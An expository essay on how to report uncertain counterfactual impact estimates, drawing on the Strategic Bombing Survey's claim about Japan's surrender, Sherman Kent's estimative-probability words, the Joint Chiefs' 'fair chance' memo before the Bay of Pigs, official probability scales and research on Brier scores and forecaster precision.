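# How to report uncertain counterfactual estimates behind high-stakes decisions

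## What a counterfactual impact estimate claims

A counterfactual claim is a statement about what would happen if an actor chose differently, or what would have happened if it had. Governments make such claims to defend wars, stimulus bills and lockdowns, and companies make them when they argue that a dangerous product would reach the market even if they held back their own version. An impact estimate also gives the size of the difference the choice makes to an outcome, such as deaths, jobs or the chance of a war. Historians, economists, epidemiologists and philosophers all study such estimates, but none of them can observe the difference directly, because only one of the two histories happens.

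### The Strategic Bombing Survey on Japan's surrender

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey published a much-quoted example in July 1946, in its summary report on the Pacific. The Survey was a civilian-led government body assigned to measure what bombing had achieved in the Second World War. Japan had surrendered on 15 August 1945, nine days after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima and six days after it bombed Nagasaki and the Soviet Union entered the war. In the Survey's opinion, Japan would have surrendered "certainly" before 31 December 1945 and "in all probability" before 1 November, even if the atomic bombs had not been dropped, the Soviet Union had not entered the war, and no invasion had been planned or contemplated.

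As such claims go, this one is unusually definite. It has dates. It still leaves a lot open once one takes it apart.

The claim has two actors, the United States and the Soviet Union, and its alternative action (the course not taken) has three parts that differ greatly in how much history they change. Removing the bombs changes two days in August, while removing any thought of an invasion changes months of American strategy and Japan's response to it. *The Historiography of Hiroshima* (Kort, 2025) describes how decoded signals from June and July 1945 showed a massive buildup of Japanese troops on Kyushu, the southern island where the Americans meant to land on 1 November. If Japan had expected no landing, it would presumably have put those troops somewhere else, and its generals might have reasoned differently about how long to hold out.

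The judgment also doesn't specify what the United States does instead. The sentence before it fills part of the gap by claiming that air supremacy "could have exerted sufficient pressure" to bring about unconditional surrender without an invasion. That implies continued bombing but leaves the targets open. Elsewhere in the same report, the Survey argues that cutting Japan's railways would have wrecked the economy more efficiently than destroying its cities one by one, and estimates that cutting the whole network would have taken 650 B-29 sorties. A railway campaign and more fire raids are different alternatives, and there is no reason to expect the same surrender date from both.

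The two sentences also describe different outcomes. The earlier one refers to unconditional surrender and the famous one only to surrender, and in the summer of 1945 Japan's leaders were divided over whether to surrender unconditionally. By the Survey's own account, three of the six members of the Supreme War Direction Council, an inner cabinet, would accept unconditional surrender, while the other three wanted to fight on unless they obtained certain conditions. The claim also shifts from what air power could have done to what Japan "certainly" would have done. "Certainly" has to mean very near 100 percent, while "in all probability" could mean 80 percent or 99.

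For decades few people checked the Survey's statement, which Kort writes acquired "talismanic status" among critics of President Truman's decision. The Survey had claimed the support of "the surviving Japanese leaders involved", so Robert Newman, a University of Iowa scholar and a veteran of the war, went back to the interrogations of those leaders. According to Kort, Newman found that the Survey could have reached its conclusion only by ignoring its own evidence. Newman judged the Survey's conclusions "fraudulent", according to the publisher's summary of his book *Truman and the Hiroshima Cult* (Michigan State University Press).

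The interviews do look lopsided against the Survey. In *Hiroshima Re-reconsidered* (American Heritage, 2025), a review of a later book by Newman, the historian Robert Maddox reports that everyone the Survey interviewed, with one "questionable exception", said Japan would have fought to the bitter end. The exception was apparently Marquis Kido, the Emperor's closest adviser. *The Levers of Influence*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, who wrote much of the summary report, quotes a historian who counted only Kido as supporting the Survey.

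Newman, Maddox and Kort all defend Truman's decision, so it would help to hear criticism of the Survey from someone who doesn't. Gentile (2001), in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*, comes closer to providing this. He worked under Barton Bernstein, a historian who thinks that Japan could have been brought to surrender in 1945 without the bomb or an invasion, though Gentile admits that the Survey's claim struck him as wrong before he began his research. He found that the bulk of the interrogations gave the claim "only very tenuous support", which is a milder charge than fraud and seems a safer one.

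Nitze had also made up his mind early. According to *The Levers of Influence*, over the Fourth of July weekend of 1945 he drafted his own plan for bombing Japan, and he expected Japan to hold out until March 1946 at the latest. A year later, the latest date had moved up to December 1945, and the estimate now included the word "certainly".

The same biography points out that none of this proves the Survey wrong. A defender can also question the value of the interrogations as evidence. An official who told the Americans in November 1945 that Japan would have fought on was making a counterfactual claim too, about a situation he had never faced. Kido had good reason to present himself as a voice of moderation, and generals may have had reasons to sound unbending. The physicist Freeman Dyson asked Robert Butow, author of the standard early study of the surrender, whether Japan would have fought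 on. Butow answered that the Japanese leaders themselves did not know.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's own narrative is probably the hardest evidence to reconcile with its claim of certainty. The Survey recounts that after Hiroshima and the Soviet attack, the split in the council persisted "exactly as before". The prime minister then used the fear of further atomic attacks to bring the Emperor into the discussion, and the Emperor decided for surrender. Without the bombs, that route to a decision would not have existed. Some other emergency might have had the same effect, such as hunger (average intake had fallen to about 1,680 calories a day) or the loss of more cities, but the Survey does not name one, as it would need to do to support a claim of certainty.

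### Impact as a difference between two probabilities

Suppose the Survey was right all the same. What would follow about the impact of the bombs and the rest? Write A for the course of action taken, B for the alternative action and O for the outcome. Then

Impact of A on O = P(O if A is done) − P(O if B is done)

The second term is the baseline, the outcome expected without the action being assessed. Let O be surrender by 31 December 1945. The first term is 1 because Japan did surrender by then. The second term is also 1 because the Survey says Japan would "certainly" have surrendered by then anyway, so the impact is zero. For surrender by 1 November, if "in all probability" means 90 percent, the impact is 10 percentage points. For surrender by 15 August, the Survey gives no baseline, and the impact could be close to 100 percentage points.

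So a single estimate can imply "it made no difference" or "it made nearly all the difference", depending on the date in O. This partly explains how people on opposite sides could use the same sentence. As Kort recounts, the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett relied on it in 1948 to argue that the bombs were the first operation of a diplomatic war against Moscow. Herbert Feis accepted it in 1961 but still defended the bombing, arguing that it ended the war soonest.

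Bernstein, writing in *The Independent Review*, cites estimates of about 100,000 deaths a week, many of them among noncombatants on the Asian continent. At that rate, about 1.1 million people would have died in the eleven weeks between 15 August and 31 October. Without the bombs, the 100,000 people whom the Survey counted as killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki would have been spared, so the net estimate is about a million lives saved by the earlier surrender. This figure deserves some caution because the weekly estimate comes from Newman. Still, a reader who takes "Japan would have surrendered by November" to mean "the bombs were pointless" overlooks the deaths that would have occurred before that later surrender.

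The Survey's alternative action also removes two causes together, the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack, that historians want to separate. *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* argues that the Soviet attack had more effect on Japan's decision than Hiroshima did. According to History News Network's *Remember the Smithsonian's Atomic Bomb Exhibit?*, the Japanese historian Sadao Asada holds the reverse, that the bomb was a direct shock to Japan's leaders and the invasion an indirect one. An estimate of the bombs' impact alone must keep the Soviet attack in both terms of the formula. The Survey's judgment therefore gives no surrender date for a Japan that faced the Soviet army without the bomb.

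### Seeing an action and taking it

P(O if A is done) can differ from the share of past cases with A in which O happened, though the two are easy to confuse. Economic sanctions are an example, because governments tend to impose them on states that already look close to war. The invented numbers below cover 200 disputes, half of them close to war from the start and half calm.

| | Sanctioned | Wars among them | Not sanctioned | Wars among them |
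|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to war | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Calm | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All disputes | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Among both the tense disputes and the calm ones, sanctioned disputes ended in war less often than unsanctioned ones. The overall rates in the bottom row show the opposite, with war following 33 percent of sanctioned disputes and 18 percent of the others. This is because the sanctioned group contained most of the tense disputes, which were more likely to end in war to begin with.

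The impact of sanctions is the difference between the war rate if all 200 states faced sanctions and the rate if none did. If all did, there would be 40 wars among the tense disputes and 5 among the calm ones, a total of 45, or 22.5 percent. If none did, there would be 50 and 10, a total of 60, or 30 percent. Sanctions therefore lower the war rate by 7.5 percentage points, whereas the naive comparison gave an increase of 15. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks this distinction in *Causality* (2000) by writing P(O | A) for the probability of O when one sees A, and P(O | do(A)) for its probability when someone steps in and does A.

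Sorting disputes into "tense" and "calm" removes the distortion here because the table records the one thing that drives both sanctions and war. Real governments also react to private warnings and intelligence that are missing from researchers' data, so sorting real disputes this way removes only some of the distortion.

A conditional forecast is a probability for an outcome given that some event or action occurs. Such a forecast can be right and still mislead someone about the action's effect. A forecaster who knows only this table should put the chance of war at 33 percent in a dispute that draws sanctions, and that answer will hold up very well over many disputes. But a minister who subtracts 18 from 33 will take the difference as evidence that sanctions cause wars.

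### Only one branch is observed

Each dispute in the table appears in only one column. A state at any one time has two potential outcomes, one with sanctions and one without, but we can observe only one of them. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). A randomized trial can still estimate an average impact. If a coin toss decided which states faced sanctions, and there were enough states, the two groups would start out alike and the difference in their war rates would estimate the average impact. The trial would not show what would have happened to any particular state in the other group, so it could not settle a single case such as Japan in August 1945.

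In *Counterfactual History*, the psychologist Tetlock (2015) gives an example of ideology standing in for missing evidence. In the early 1990s he asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to think it probably would, and liberals that it probably would not. The answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have served as an item in a test of political ideology. Both camps agreed that an assassin nearly killed Reagan in 1981, so both could easily imagine a world without his presidency. They disagreed about what that world would have led to, and no observation could prove either camp wrong.

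Some of the material around a claim can still be tested. A researcher can compare a report with what its own witnesses said, as Newman did, or score the same experts on questions whose answers become known. Simulated histories go further, because a researcher can run both branches. These tests help judge how far to trust the person or the method, but they cannot reveal what would have happened in the missing branch.

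### What "might" and "would" commit a speaker to

Philosophers have argued since the late 1960s about whether there is any fact about what would have happened under a different decision, since nobody can observe it. The argument depends on the meaning of words like "would" and "might", which official reports use freely.

David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) analyzes counterfactual statements in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have gone. Roughly, "if A had happened, O would have happened" is true when O holds in all the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. Lewis defines "O might have happened" as the denial of "O would not have happened", so it requires O to hold in at least some of those worlds. On this definition, "might not" contradicts "would". The Survey's critics can therefore refute its claim that Japan would have surrendered in 1945 without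 the bombs by showing only that Japan might have fought on into 1946.

Robert Stalnaker's theory, first set out in *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), makes the critic's job harder because it picks out a single nearest world for each supposition. Either it is true that Japan would have surrendered by December, or it is true that it would not have. (Stalnaker later allowed that when several worlds tie for nearest, neither statement is determinately true, though "one or the other" still is.) A critic who says Japan "might" have fought on is then typically expressing ignorance, meaning that for all anyone knows, it would have. This points to a gap in the evidence but does not yet refute the claim that Japan would have surrendered.

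Lewis and Stalnaker disagree about how a coin that nobody tossed would have landed. For Lewis, it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would have landed tails, because either might have happened. For Stalnaker, either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails, but it may be indeterminate which.

In *Most Counterfactuals Are False*, a paper that has circulated in draft for years, Alan Hájek takes Lewis's side and extends the argument to most ordinary counterfactuals. He argues that "The coin would have landed heads" is false because the coin might have landed tails. This is so even if the coin is weighted towards heads, as long as tails has some chance. If quantum mechanics is right, almost everything has some chance of going otherwise. A dropped cup has a tiny chance of flying sideways, so it might fly sideways, so it is false that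 it would fall. By the same reasoning, most of the plain "would" statements that people make about unrealized events are false. The argument still allows statements about chances, such as "The cup would very probably fall."

Many philosophers find this hard to accept. One response, Stalnaker's, is that "might not" does not contradict "would". Another is that freakish outcomes do not occur in the nearest worlds. Lewis said roughly this about events that are both improbable and remarkable, which he called quasi-miracles. A third is that speakers ordinarily ignore remote possibilities, much as someone who says "the fridge is empty" ignores the air in it.

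These replies seem fairly persuasive for cups, where the exceptions are freak quantum events. They are much less persuasive for the Survey, because a council that has split three to three has a substantial chance of staying deadlocked until January. So one can stay neutral on the semantics and still take Hájek's practical advice to state the chance when making claims about governments.

A claim that something "might" have happened does not state an impact. For Lewis, it is true if the thing happens in even a few of the nearest worlds, and for Stalnaker, it is true if we merely don't know that the thing would not have happened. "Without sanctions, the war might not have happened" is true whether peace had a 2 percent or a 60 percent chance without sanctions. It is true even if sanctions had no impact and the chance of peace was 60 percent either way, because "might" does not compare the chance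 without sanctions to the chance with them. "Could" is often weaker still, because it may describe only a capacity, and capacities often go unused. For example, the Survey wrote that air power could have exerted enough pressure.

"Would probably" is more informative. "Without sanctions, the war would probably not have happened" excludes the 2 percent case, since "probably" means more likely than not. But it could still mean 55 percent or 95 percent, and experiments show that readers attach very different numbers to such phrases. The sentence also gives only one of the two terms in the formula. If the chance of peace is 60 percent without sanctions and 58 percent with them, the sentence is true, but the impact is only two percentage points.

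### Scoring a probability, and trusting it

When a claim includes a number, readers can ask how accurate the number is. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster says "70 percent" on a hundred occasions, the event should occur on about seventy of them.

Calibration alone is not very useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Suppose a second forecaster announces 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest, and it rains on 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are more useful because they separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't.

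The Brier score registers the difference. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed it in 1950. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, one takes the forecast probability, subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares the result, and averages over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Say a forecaster gives 90 percent to an event that happens, 70 percent to one that does not, and 20 percent to another that does not:

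[(0.9 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.18

Answering 50 percent to every question gives a score of 0.25. Being certain of something false gives a score of 1, the worst possible. In the rainy town, the first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second scores 0.09.

This scoring requires a known outcome, and a counterfactual has none. Nobody can enter a 0 or a 1 for whether Japan would have surrendered without the atomic bombs. Very rare events pose a related problem. Tetlock notes that it is very hard to measure how well calibrated anyone is at odds of one in a million, and he suggests at least checking for coherence. For example, it is incoherent to give the same probability to being paralyzed in a car accident within a week and within a year. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that someone could fail such a test and still be a pretty good forecaster.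 Passing it is not much of an achievement either. The Survey passes because it expressed more confidence in surrender by December than in surrender by November, and the later deadline includes every case covered by the earlier one.

That leaves confidence, which means how good the evidence behind a probability is. Two people can both say 50 percent with different confidence, one about a coin that she has tossed a thousand times and the other about a civil war in a country he first read about this morning. One more news report should change his estimate a good deal, while ten more tosses should hardly change hers.

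The Survey's "certainly" did not allow for this distinction, although its staff knew that the evidence was thin in places. In a companion report, *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946), the United States Strategic Bombing Survey acknowledged that it relied chiefly on testimony. It could not question the former premiers Tojo and Koiso or the foreign minister Togo, who were all awaiting trial, and General Anami, the war minister, had killed himself. The Survey felt that their testimony would not have materially changed the general picture, which is itself a counterfactual claim. Gentile adds that the staff collected its data in about three months, and that the air force and navy officers attached to the Survey fought over the drafts because each service wanted credit for the victory.

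Evidence like this might support a fairly high probability that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, but it cannot support much confidence in that probability. The Survey could have specified a scenario in which the United States kept up its blockade and conventional bombing but dropped no atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union stayed neutral. It could then have given the probability of unconditional surrender by 31 December as a percentage, and added that its confidence in the figure was low because most of the Japanese leaders it had questioned expected the war to last longer.

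## The Bay of Pigs and the meaning of probability words

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates told the US government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Yugoslavia, a communist state, had broken with Moscow three years earlier, and its Soviet-allied neighbors were building up their armies. Sherman Kent, a historian on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said that his own were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The answer jolted the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

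Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had in mind. One had been thinking of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between, yet all had agreed to the same sentence in the office's twenty-ninth estimate. Kent writes that the members' failure to communicate with each other shook him more than their failure to communicate with the reader.

The analysts did use numbers for some questions. In a 13 February draft of the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), they estimated that the Yugoslav army could resist a full Soviet invasion for about a month if it concentrated in the mountains, and could hold off the neighboring satellite armies for about three months. They gave no number for the chance of an invasion. They did not believe that the Kremlin would risk a world war just to overthrow Tito, the Yugoslav leader, but they found that recent signs neither proved nor disproved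 an intention to attack, and wrote that the possibility "cannot be overlooked". This seems an odd place to stop using numbers, since the length of a campaign that nobody has started is surely no easier to estimate than the chance that it will start.

No invasion came in 1951. If the board members had written down their odds, we could now score the outcome as 0, which would give the lowest estimate a Brier score of 0.04, Kent's 0.42 and the highest 0.64. One case is weak evidence of who was the better forecaster. But nobody can score "serious possibility", and each member could later remember it as having meant whatever turned out to be right.

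Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first tried to attach odds to eleven phrases, but decided that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the odds instead and kept five grades.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 |
| Probable | 75% | 12 |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 |
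| Probably not | 30% | 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 |

The scale has no grade for a 15 percent chance, and Kent's own note to readers defines "unlikely" as about one chance in four, although the chart has 30 percent. Synonyms also multiplied, and "we believe" came to mean "probable", which raised the question of what "we believe it likely" meant. Taken literally, the phrase would be 75 percent of 75 percent, or about 56 percent. Kent ruled that "likely" alone should set the odds, regardless of the introductory verb.

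Sherman Kent never got his chart of probability words printed in the back of every estimate, as some supporters wanted. Colleagues he called "poets" thought the exercise gave language a "bogus precision", and others laughed. In *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, Kesselman (2008) examined 58 years of estimates and found that analysts still conveyed their judgments inconsistently.

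### "A fair chance of ultimate success"

In early 1961 the CIA was training about a thousand Cuban exiles to land in Cuba and set off the overthrow of Fidel Castro. On 28 January, eight days into his term, President Kennedy asked for a reassessment of the plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent their evaluation to the secretary of defense on 3 February. Despite the shortcomings they had found, they thought the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

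Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, retell Peter Wyden's 1979 account of that phrase. The Chiefs had privately put the odds at about 30 percent. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought others would take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favorable. Gray later concluded that his vague language had enabled a strategic blunder.

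The 30 percent figure does not appear in the memo. It presumably comes from what people remembered after they knew the invasion had failed, so it warrants some caution. The misreading is still easy to believe, because it has happened since. The Black Vault's *Chronology of Document Releases Related to the Formulation of U.S. Foreign Policy* (1997) summarizes the memo as "guarded approval" of the various parts of the plan, a phrase that does not suggest odds of more than two to one against success.

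The Yugoslav estimate had concerned what Moscow would do. The Chiefs were estimating the effect of a landing their own government was considering, so their reader needed an impact estimate, which is the chance of Castro's fall with the landing minus the chance without it. "A fair chance" is only a vague estimate of the chance with the landing, and it leaves out the baseline.

According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a guide to the declassified documents, the CIA official behind the plan, Richard Bissell, argued that Castro grew stronger every day and that soon only drastic measures could unseat him. On that view, the baseline, or the chance that Castro would fall without the landing, was close to zero, and the landing's impact was nearly the full 30 points. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted to wait and build up support among other countries in the Americas. If his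 approach had, say, a 15 percent chance of bringing Castro down, then choosing the landing instead gained only 15 points. The memo does not compare the landing with either waiting or Rusk's diplomacy.

It is also unclear which outcome the 30 percent referred to. The study enclosed with the memo lists three tasks for the exiles: to invade, to hold a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and spark uprisings, and to join the guerrillas in the hills if driven off. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the force should manage the invasion and the retreat to the hills, and gave the beachhead-and-uprisings task "a fair chance of success". In the main memo, the same phrase describes the "ultimate success" of the whole plan. Uprisings could break out and still fail, so the task and the whole plan should have different chances of success.

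Both also depended on a condition. The Chiefs wrote that ultimate success would require "a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces". They did not specify whose forces those would be, and if they were American, the action under review was a different and much larger one. As an illustration, if the exiles had a 75 percent chance of holding the beachhead, and an uprising strong enough to topple Castro had a 40 percent chance of following if they did, the chance of both would be 30 percent. When the two probabilities are reported separately, readers can see which is the greater concern.

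That would have helped in March, when the plan changed. The evaluation of 3 February concerned a landing near the port of Trinidad, which Kennedy found too conspicuous. Bissell (1961) recorded in *Revised Cuban Operation* that the plans presented on 11 March had met political objections, and the CIA moved the landing about 100 miles west to a thinly populated swamp, the Bay of Pigs. According to the State Department summary, the Chiefs called the new plan "feasible" but thought Trinidad had offered better prospects, and they noted that the new site's inaccessibility might limit support from the Cuban population. If that cut the chance of a successful uprising from 40 percent to 20, the overall chance fell from 30 percent to 15, a drop the word "feasible" doesn't convey.

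The exiles landed on 17 April, after Kennedy had postponed a second air strike on Castro's airfields, and had lost by the 19th. Their defeat does not show that 30 percent was too high, since an operation with a 30 percent chance of success will usually fail, and the operation had changed since the Chiefs assessed it in February.

Gray's belief that his wording enabled the blunder is a counterfactual claim, and the record gives some reason to doubt it. The CIA was more encouraging than the Chiefs. The A-Mark Foundation quotes an account of an internal briefing on 30 January, where CIA planners preparing to brief the Chiefs' representatives called the likelihood of success "very high", by which they meant holding the landing area long enough to bring in a provisional government. The foundation also reports that Bissell wrote in February that the exiles had "a good chance of overthrowing" Castro.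 He argued for the plan at a White House meeting the same month. Kennedy had doubts throughout, but according to the State Department summary, a telegram of 13 April from the brigade's Marine adviser largely settled them. The inquiry after the failure found that the Chiefs had given the impression of approving the final plan despite their reservations, so clearer words from them might have mattered, though no one knows how much.

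A better memo would have read roughly: "If the exile brigade lands at Trinidad with its planned air strikes and no American troops, there is about a 30 percent chance that Castro will lose power within a year, compared with about 5 percent if it does not land. Our confidence is low because the estimate depends mainly on a popular uprising, and we have little evidence on whether one would occur." The one-year limit and the 5 percent are invented, but the Chiefs would have had to choose a time limit and a baseline probability, and Kennedy could then have asked how they chose them.

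### The scales that officials use now

Three official vocabularies have since assigned numerical ranges to probability words, as Kent wanted. The January 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines the terms for American intelligence analysts. British analysts use a "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted its current ranges in 2010 guidance to its authors.

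| US directive | British yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, up to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, about 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, about 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
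| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, about 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, about 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, about 95% or more | Virtually certain, 99–100% |

The same word can mean different things in different columns. A 60 percent chance is "likely" for an intelligence analyst in either country, but not for a climate scientist. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The British scale has gaps between its ranges and no phrase for an even chance.

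All three would have called the Chiefs' 30 percent "unlikely". Gray might understandably have balked at that. Kent noted in a footnote that a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" will probably sound more negative than the author intends. "Unlikely" draws attention to the failure and "a fair chance" to the success, even when both stand for the same number. Kent advised using a few more words, though writing "30 percent" is shorter.

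The IPCC asks its authors to rate their confidence separately, on five levels from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. An author can therefore report that an outcome is likely but that the evidence for this is thin. Under the American directive, which also separates the two ideas, analysts should not put a confidence level and a probability phrase in the same sentence.

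In practice, people mix up probability and confidence. Friedman and colleagues cite the January 2017 intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election, which printed a chart of fourteen probability terms but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader cannot tell whether the agencies disagreed about the probability or about the quality of the evidence.

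In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities they took from sentences in an IPCC report. People's answers departed from the official meanings even when they had the official definitions to consult, so Kent's chart on the inside back cover would probably have helped readers less than he hoped. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), Budescu and another group of colleagues repeated the exercise with members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants who saw only the phrases gave answers closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Those who saw each phrase with its numerical range beside it gave answers nearer to the official meaning.

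### "Possible", "may" and "could"

Kent deliberately left "possible" and its synonyms off his scale, listing "could", "may", "might", "perhaps" and "conceivable" among them. Analysts were to use "possible" when something was neither certain nor impossible and they could not estimate its chances any more closely. Kent pointed out that a win is possible for every horse in a ten-horse race, even one with three legs. He also banned adjectives in front of "possible".

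His colleague Abbot Smith repeated the rule five years later. For Smith (1969), in *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates*, "possible" or "may be" true "constitutes no judgment of probability". It means only that the thing is not out of the question, though by mentioning it at all the analyst implies that it is worth bearing in mind. (Smith also treated "probably" as about a 60 percent chance, where Kent's chart had 75, so even these two did not share a scale.)

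The rule gives analysts an honest way to admit ignorance, but also an easy way to avoid being wrong. Smith defended the CIA's record on the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 by writing that the agency had called the invasions possible in its papers without calling them likely. That was true, but it would have been equally true if the Soviets had not invaded. Philosophers disagree about what "might" commits a speaker to, but on every account it commits them to little.

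Readers do attach meaning to these words. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that when researchers asked people to put a number on "possible", the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. The magazine Foreknowledge (2012) printed a British Ministry of Defence scale on which "may" and "possibly" cover every chance from 10 to 60 percent. On that scale, someone who used "may" for the Bay of Pigs landing would have been correct under both Gray's reading and Kennedy's.

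The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková found in *Can > Will* (2013) that people tend to use "can" for the most extreme outcome in a range, however rare it is, and that others who hear what "can" happen believe it to be fairly probable. So a minister who sees forecasts of 5,000 to 50,000 new jobs might announce that a policy "could create 50,000 jobs". The statement is accurate, but many listeners will take 50,000 to be roughly the expected result.

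Impact estimates are especially prone to this problem because they are rarely tested against events. Smith notes that analysts often predict how other countries would respond to an action that the United States then doesn't take, so nobody learns whether they were right. Forecasters who keep writing "could" about next month's elections will start to look evasive, but they don't run that risk when they write it about actions nobody takes.

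### Does a number claim too much?

Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what the difference is between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". The US National Intelligence Council made a similar point in 2007, explaining that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". This old complaint about bogus precision combines several claims that researchers can test separately: that analysts cannot make such fine distinctions, that numbers make officials bolder than the evidence warrants, and that having to produce a number makes analysts overconfident.

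Friedman and colleagues tested whether forecasters can make the distinctions. They took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by the research arm of US intelligence, in which 1,832 people gave percentages for 380 questions about world events between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of the range a phrase would cover and measured how much the Brier scores worsened. "We judge", for example, means only that something is more likely than not, so every forecast above 50 percent became 75 percent. The average increases in error were as follows.

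| Forecasters | US directive's terms | Three confidence levels | "We judge" or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2%) | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Cruder wording destroyed more information, especially for the best forecasters. But the first column is fairly favorable to the directive. With seven well-defined phrases, ordinary forecasters lost almost no information, and the median loss for superforecasters was only 1.7 percent.

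The exercise assumes a reader who knows the scale and takes the middle of each range. It therefore leaves out misunderstanding, which accounts for nearly all of the damage in the Chiefs' case. If their 30 percent was exactly right, a reader given that number can expect a Brier score of 0.21. Rounding to 32.5 percent, the middle of the directive's "unlikely" range, makes the expected score about 0.3 percent worse. Reading "a fair chance" as 65 percent raises it to 0.33, which is 58 percent worse.

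The answer to Lowenthal's question depends on the forecaster. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven categories, so for that group the difference between 60 and 70 percent is informative. For a typical participant outside that group, Friedman and colleagues' statistical model implies fewer than four. That figure is probably too low, because their method counts a finer scale as useful only when the gain is statistically clear, which is hard to establish for someone who made few forecasts. Even so, this doesn't justify reporting 63 percent. The forecasters seem to have known this, since about three-quarters of their answers were multiples of five.

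The ability did not depend on education or numeracy once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill, but an hour of training in probability improved it. Rounding the most extreme forecasts, those near 0 or 100 percent, slightly improved the median score across all participants. This supports the skeptics, because it suggests that many people who say 99 percent should give a less extreme estimate.

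In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser used survey experiments with national security professionals to test whether numbers make officials reckless. Participants read about proposed actions, and some saw the chances in words while others saw them in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This is the opposite of what the objection predicts, and it suggests that "30 percent" might have made Kennedy more cautious. But answering a survey about a hypothetical operation is different from deciding on a real one as president.

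The same study supports the worry about analysts. When participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, asking for numbers made them more overconfident, particularly those who were already poor at the task.

Friedman has since measured the overconfidence. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he collected more than 60,000 judgments from about 2,000 national security officials in over forty countries, on questions whose answers he could check. When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true less than 60 percent of the time. Someone who says 90 percent about statements that are true 60 percent of the time averages a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time.

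This result is a good reason to discount any official's 90 percent, but not to ask officials for words instead of numbers. An official who believes something at 90 percent and calls it "very likely" will be just as wrong, and nobody will be able to measure by how much. Friedman could find the error because the officials gave figures, and he also found that about two minutes of training reduced it.

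None of these experiments concerned a counterfactual claim. The tournament questions closed an average of 76 days after a forecast was made, and each then had an answer. It seems reasonable to expect that people who can distinguish a 60 percent chance from a 75 percent chance when forecasting next month's events can make similar distinctions when judging an action under discussion, but the evidence for that is indirect.

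The invasion's planners did produce one number of the kind the skeptics fear. A secret paper of 16 March 1961, which the National Archives has released, estimated that 25 percent of Cubans would actively support a well-armed force with a foothold in Cuba, and that at most 20 percent would oppose it. The same paper put the number of people then in active resistance at no more than 3,000. Cuba had about seven million inhabitants, so the estimate implied that active resistance would grow to well over a million people after the landing.

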